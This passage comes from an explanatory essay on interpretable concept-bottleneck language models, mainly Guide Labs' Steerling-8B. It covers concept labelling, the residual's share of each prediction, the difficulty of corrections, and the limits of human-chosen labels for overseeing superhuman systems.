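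The parts always add up to the original hidden state, so the split alone doesn't block any information. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) had described a stricter design without a residual, in which every prediction had to pass through the concepts. The released model has a residual, so training has to push the model to use the concepts. Training randomly drops some of the residual (10% at first and 30% later) and penalises the unknown units when they fail to reproduce what the known concepts leave out.

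No list of concepts on this scale existed, so Guide Labs built one, called Atlas. A language model wrote about 500 million short tags for 44 million passages of text. Software grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 clusters whose tags did not belong together. A language model named the rest, and the company merged near-duplicates. This process can find only concepts that a language model can put into words when it reads a passage. It might pick up an unnamed concept if enough tags describe it in similar ways. A tacit concept would probably produce scattered tags and end up among the discarded clusters.

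Guide Labs tested a sample of the labels on people. Nine annotators saw only the words most typical of a concept's passages, and in 55% of their responses they judged that the words formed a recognisable concept. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, Atlas's labels scored 3.98 out of 5 for how well they fitted the words, compared with 3.50 for labels written by other annotators and 2.72 or less for labels of similar but different concepts. The Atlas labels therefore suit the word lists, but a harder test, and one more likely to expose a misleading label, would have readers use a label to tell passages that show the concept from near misses. The training labels are also fairly loose. A smaller model assigned them to 11 billion passages, and on new text its choices averaged 2.94 out of 5 for relevance, where 2 meant "at least minimally present".

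To find out how much of a prediction comes from concepts, the company calculates

share = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

where each term is the size of that part's contribution to a token's score. The share averaged 87.6% in the base model and 89.3% after further training to follow instructions, which leaves 12.4% and 10.7% for the residual. Labelled and unlabelled concepts count together here, so people can read less than this from the labels. The formula also ignores whether contributions are positive or negative. If the known concepts contribute +4, the unknown ones −3 and the residual +1, the concepts' share is 7/8, or 87.5%, yet the residual is worth half of the final score of 2.

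It isn't clear how much the model needs the residual. The drop on HellaSwag mentioned earlier, from about 0.36 to 0.31, came from training a model of about 1.5 billion parameters without a residual from the start. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that removing the residual from the finished eight-billion-parameter model had only a small effect on several tasks. Both results can be right, because a model may need the residual while it learns and depend on it less afterwards. The test on the finished model is more relevant to understanding the model's reasons, but it leaves all the unlabelled units in place.

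New concepts could turn up in the unlabelled units. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) explains how the company names each unit from the tokens whose scores it raises most. One unit favours British spellings, another the word for "you" in six languages, and another broken characters. People could already describe these concepts, which were missing only from the list the model trained on, so none of them fills a vocabulary gap. The unlabelled units are also somewhat less coherent by the company's own measure, with typical scores of 0.20–0.30 against 0.35–0.45 for the labelled ones. The naming method works only for concepts that show up as particular words, and a unit that responded to a weak step in an argument might not favour any.

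Corrections proved harder than the exact split suggests. Ismail and colleagues had proposed setting an unwanted concept to zero or rescaling it. To strengthen a concept in Steerling, Guide Labs adds its direction to the hidden state in the earlier layers. After the main training run, this often failed, especially for rarer concepts, and roughly a third never became active at any strength. The company then trained the model to respond to these additions, using text with concept labels for individual tokens. A language model scored the output from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for the quality of the text. After this and other changes, the combined score rose from 1.02 to 1.15, but putting the concept's label and description in the prompt had scored 1.16 with the earlier version. Pushing a text towards a topic is also easier than correcting one mistaken reason in an otherwise sound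 answer.

A poster in the forum thread *Steerling-8B* objected that training on concept labels could make the model appear interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. This is wrong about the last step, because the concepts' contributions are part of the sum that determines the token. But all 32 layers come before that sum, and they may determine the answer in a way that the concept scores don't describe. A label can also be incomplete, as in the August paper's example of a unit labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender.

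The most encouraging finding comes from Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), which reports that larger models separate concepts more cleanly and that more training data brings their concepts closer to people's. A language model measured this closeness by rating, from 1 to 5, how well the top tokens of a labelled concept matched its label. The ratings improved over a thousandfold range of computing power in two types of language model. At full size, however, Steerling scored 3.77, slightly below the forecast of 3.87. During its main training run, the score peaked near 4 in the first third and then slipped to 3.73, although the model was still getting more data. One of the fitted curves is compatible with a ceiling anywhere between about 3.8 and the maximum of 5.

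All these measurements come from the developer, and Steerling is not superhuman. It averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 60.0% for Meta's Llama 3 8B, which was trained with more computing power. The alignment score covers only labelled concepts, so it could keep rising while a more capable model represented its new concepts in the unlabelled units or the residual.

### Corrections that reach the residual

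Suppose a token's score in Steerling is the sum of 2.0 from the concept "football", 1.0 from an unlabelled unit and 0.5 from the residual. Setting "football" to zero to correct a mistake leaves a score of 1.5. If the unlabelled unit also responds to football, part of the mistake remains.

Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, address this in image classifiers by letting the residual change along with the concept. For each image, their model predicts average scores for the labelled concepts and for 20 unlabelled residual variables. It also predicts a table of covariances, which records how uncertain each score is and which scores tend to be off together. When a user corrects a concept, the model works out what the residual variables should be in light of the new value. With one concept and one residual variable, the rule is

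new residual = old residual + (covariance / concept's variance) × (corrected score − old score)

Suppose the model gives "webbed feet" a score of −1. A user marks the feature as present, and the model raises the score to 3, a value from the high end of its predictions on the training images. If the score has a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1 with a residual variable, that variable rises by ½ × 4 = 2, for example from −1.5 to 0.5. The probability that it is "on" then rises from 18% to 62%. A residual variable with no covariance with "webbed feet" does not change.

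The researchers also trained the model on cases where they had replaced every concept with its true value, so it would learn to use corrections. They tested it on the usual bird photographs and on photographs of 50 kinds of animal, after removing most of the concepts.

| Model | Birds, 22 of 112 concepts | Animals, 9 of 85 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard concept layer | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Hard layer with covariances between concepts | 49.0% | 68.4% |
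| The same with a residual | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary network | 64.8% | 92.5% |
| Simple classifier given the true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |

On the birds, accuracy rose above 90% after the researchers corrected all 22 concepts. A simple classifier given only the true concepts reaches 84.9%, so the residual was adding information that the concepts lacked. The extra training mattered most when the residual was large. Without that training, corrections hardly changed the accuracy of a model with 500 residual variables, because the model relied on the residual instead of the concepts. After the training, corrections worked about as well for 500 variables as for 20.

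This improves on a residual that ignores corrections, but the adjustment is based on statistical association rather than meaning. If most of the web-footed birds in the training photographs were on water, correcting "webbed feet" might also shift a variable that responds to water, and the user would have no way of noticing. The reported accuracies are also averages over random choices of concepts to correct, so they could hide setbacks like the ones Verghese and colleagues found when they corrected concepts one at a time.

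The method would be hard to apply to Steerling, because the table of covariances grows with the square of the number of variables. The table has 903 distinct entries for 22 concepts and 20 residual variables, but would have 9.1 billion for Steerling's 134,928 known and unknown concepts. That is more than the model has parameters, and the model would need a new table for every token. In small models, the table may help people find missing concepts, as Marcou and colleagues suggest. If a residual variable moves with "webbed feet" and "long neck", people can start to guess what it represents.

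### Can labels chosen by people be enough?

There is a good argument that no layer of human-chosen concepts could make a superhuman system understandable. If part of the system's advantage comes from concepts that people lack, that part is either lost at the layer or bypasses it. The layer is then least able to explain what people could not have worked out themselves, which is where they most need help. Adding labels does not help with concepts that nobody can learn, and it is slow for the rest because people have to find, learn and test each one while the models keep changing. Even a complete set of labels would show only what the system concluded about a case, without showing how. For example, a chess program might correctly label a king unsafe based on a calculation that no player could follow.

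The argument depends on where the system's advantage comes from. A system that beats people through new uses of known concepts, as AlphaGo may have done with move 37, could pass everything through labelled units and lose nothing. People could then in principle read every reason, though there may be too many to get through. Steerling has up to 160 active concepts per token, so a 400-token answer can involve as many as 64,000 contributions, most of them from unlabelled units.

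Defenders of concept layers can reply that a layer can grow, and that it needs to cover only what the people overseeing the system have to know. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* limits its guarantee to particular questions about a model's outputs, and anticipates libraries of concepts that users can audit and extend. Guide Labs hopes to reach millions of concepts. The number of parameters is no great obstacle, since the whole concept module makes up about 4% of Steerling and would make up less than 1% of the largest models if the list of concepts stayed the same. Oversight may need far fewer than millions of concepts. A hospital that wants to know whether a diagnosis depended on the patient's race needs a reliable unit for race, but it doesn't have to understand the rest of the diagnosis. About 38 of Steerling's labels concern demographic groups, and only about eight were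 chosen for their relevance to whether the model behaves as intended.

But the hospital also needs to know that race doesn't affect the diagnosis by another route. It can investigate this without understanding the other route, by trying to predict patients' race from the unlabelled part of the model. It has to look for more than correlations, because Steerling's training penalises only linear dependence between known and unknown concepts, so nonlinear dependence can remain. For example, if a known score is −1, 0 or 1 equally often and an unlabelled score is its square, their correlation is zero even though the known score determines the unlabelled one. If the hospital does find information about race, it still has to alter that information to see whether the diagnosis depends on it.

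So the reply works for questions that people can state in advance and in their own terms. It is much weaker when the danger depends on something people can't understand, or on a combination of harmless-looking concepts that nobody thought to list. For example, an engineer who has to approve a superhuman system's design for a bridge could use the layer to confirm that the system had considered wind and metal fatigue. But whether the bridge will stand may depend on what the layer leaves out, so the engineer still has to test the bridge.

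A designer who doesn't yet know which kinds of concept are missing may need all of these remedies in one system:

| Kind | Remedy | Remaining risk | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed | Describe the concept, label the training data and add a unit | The description covers only part of what the model uses | Newcomers sort new cases from the description alone, and the leak shrinks |
| Tacit | Define a unit by prototypes and the verdicts of trained raters | Readers and annotators follow the written label, and raters' skill fades | Raters regularly judge new cases with known answers |
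| Inaccessible | Accept lower accuracy, or keep a side channel | The channel resists corrections or carries information it shouldn't | Researchers compare the answers it changed with the truth, and test it for forbidden information |
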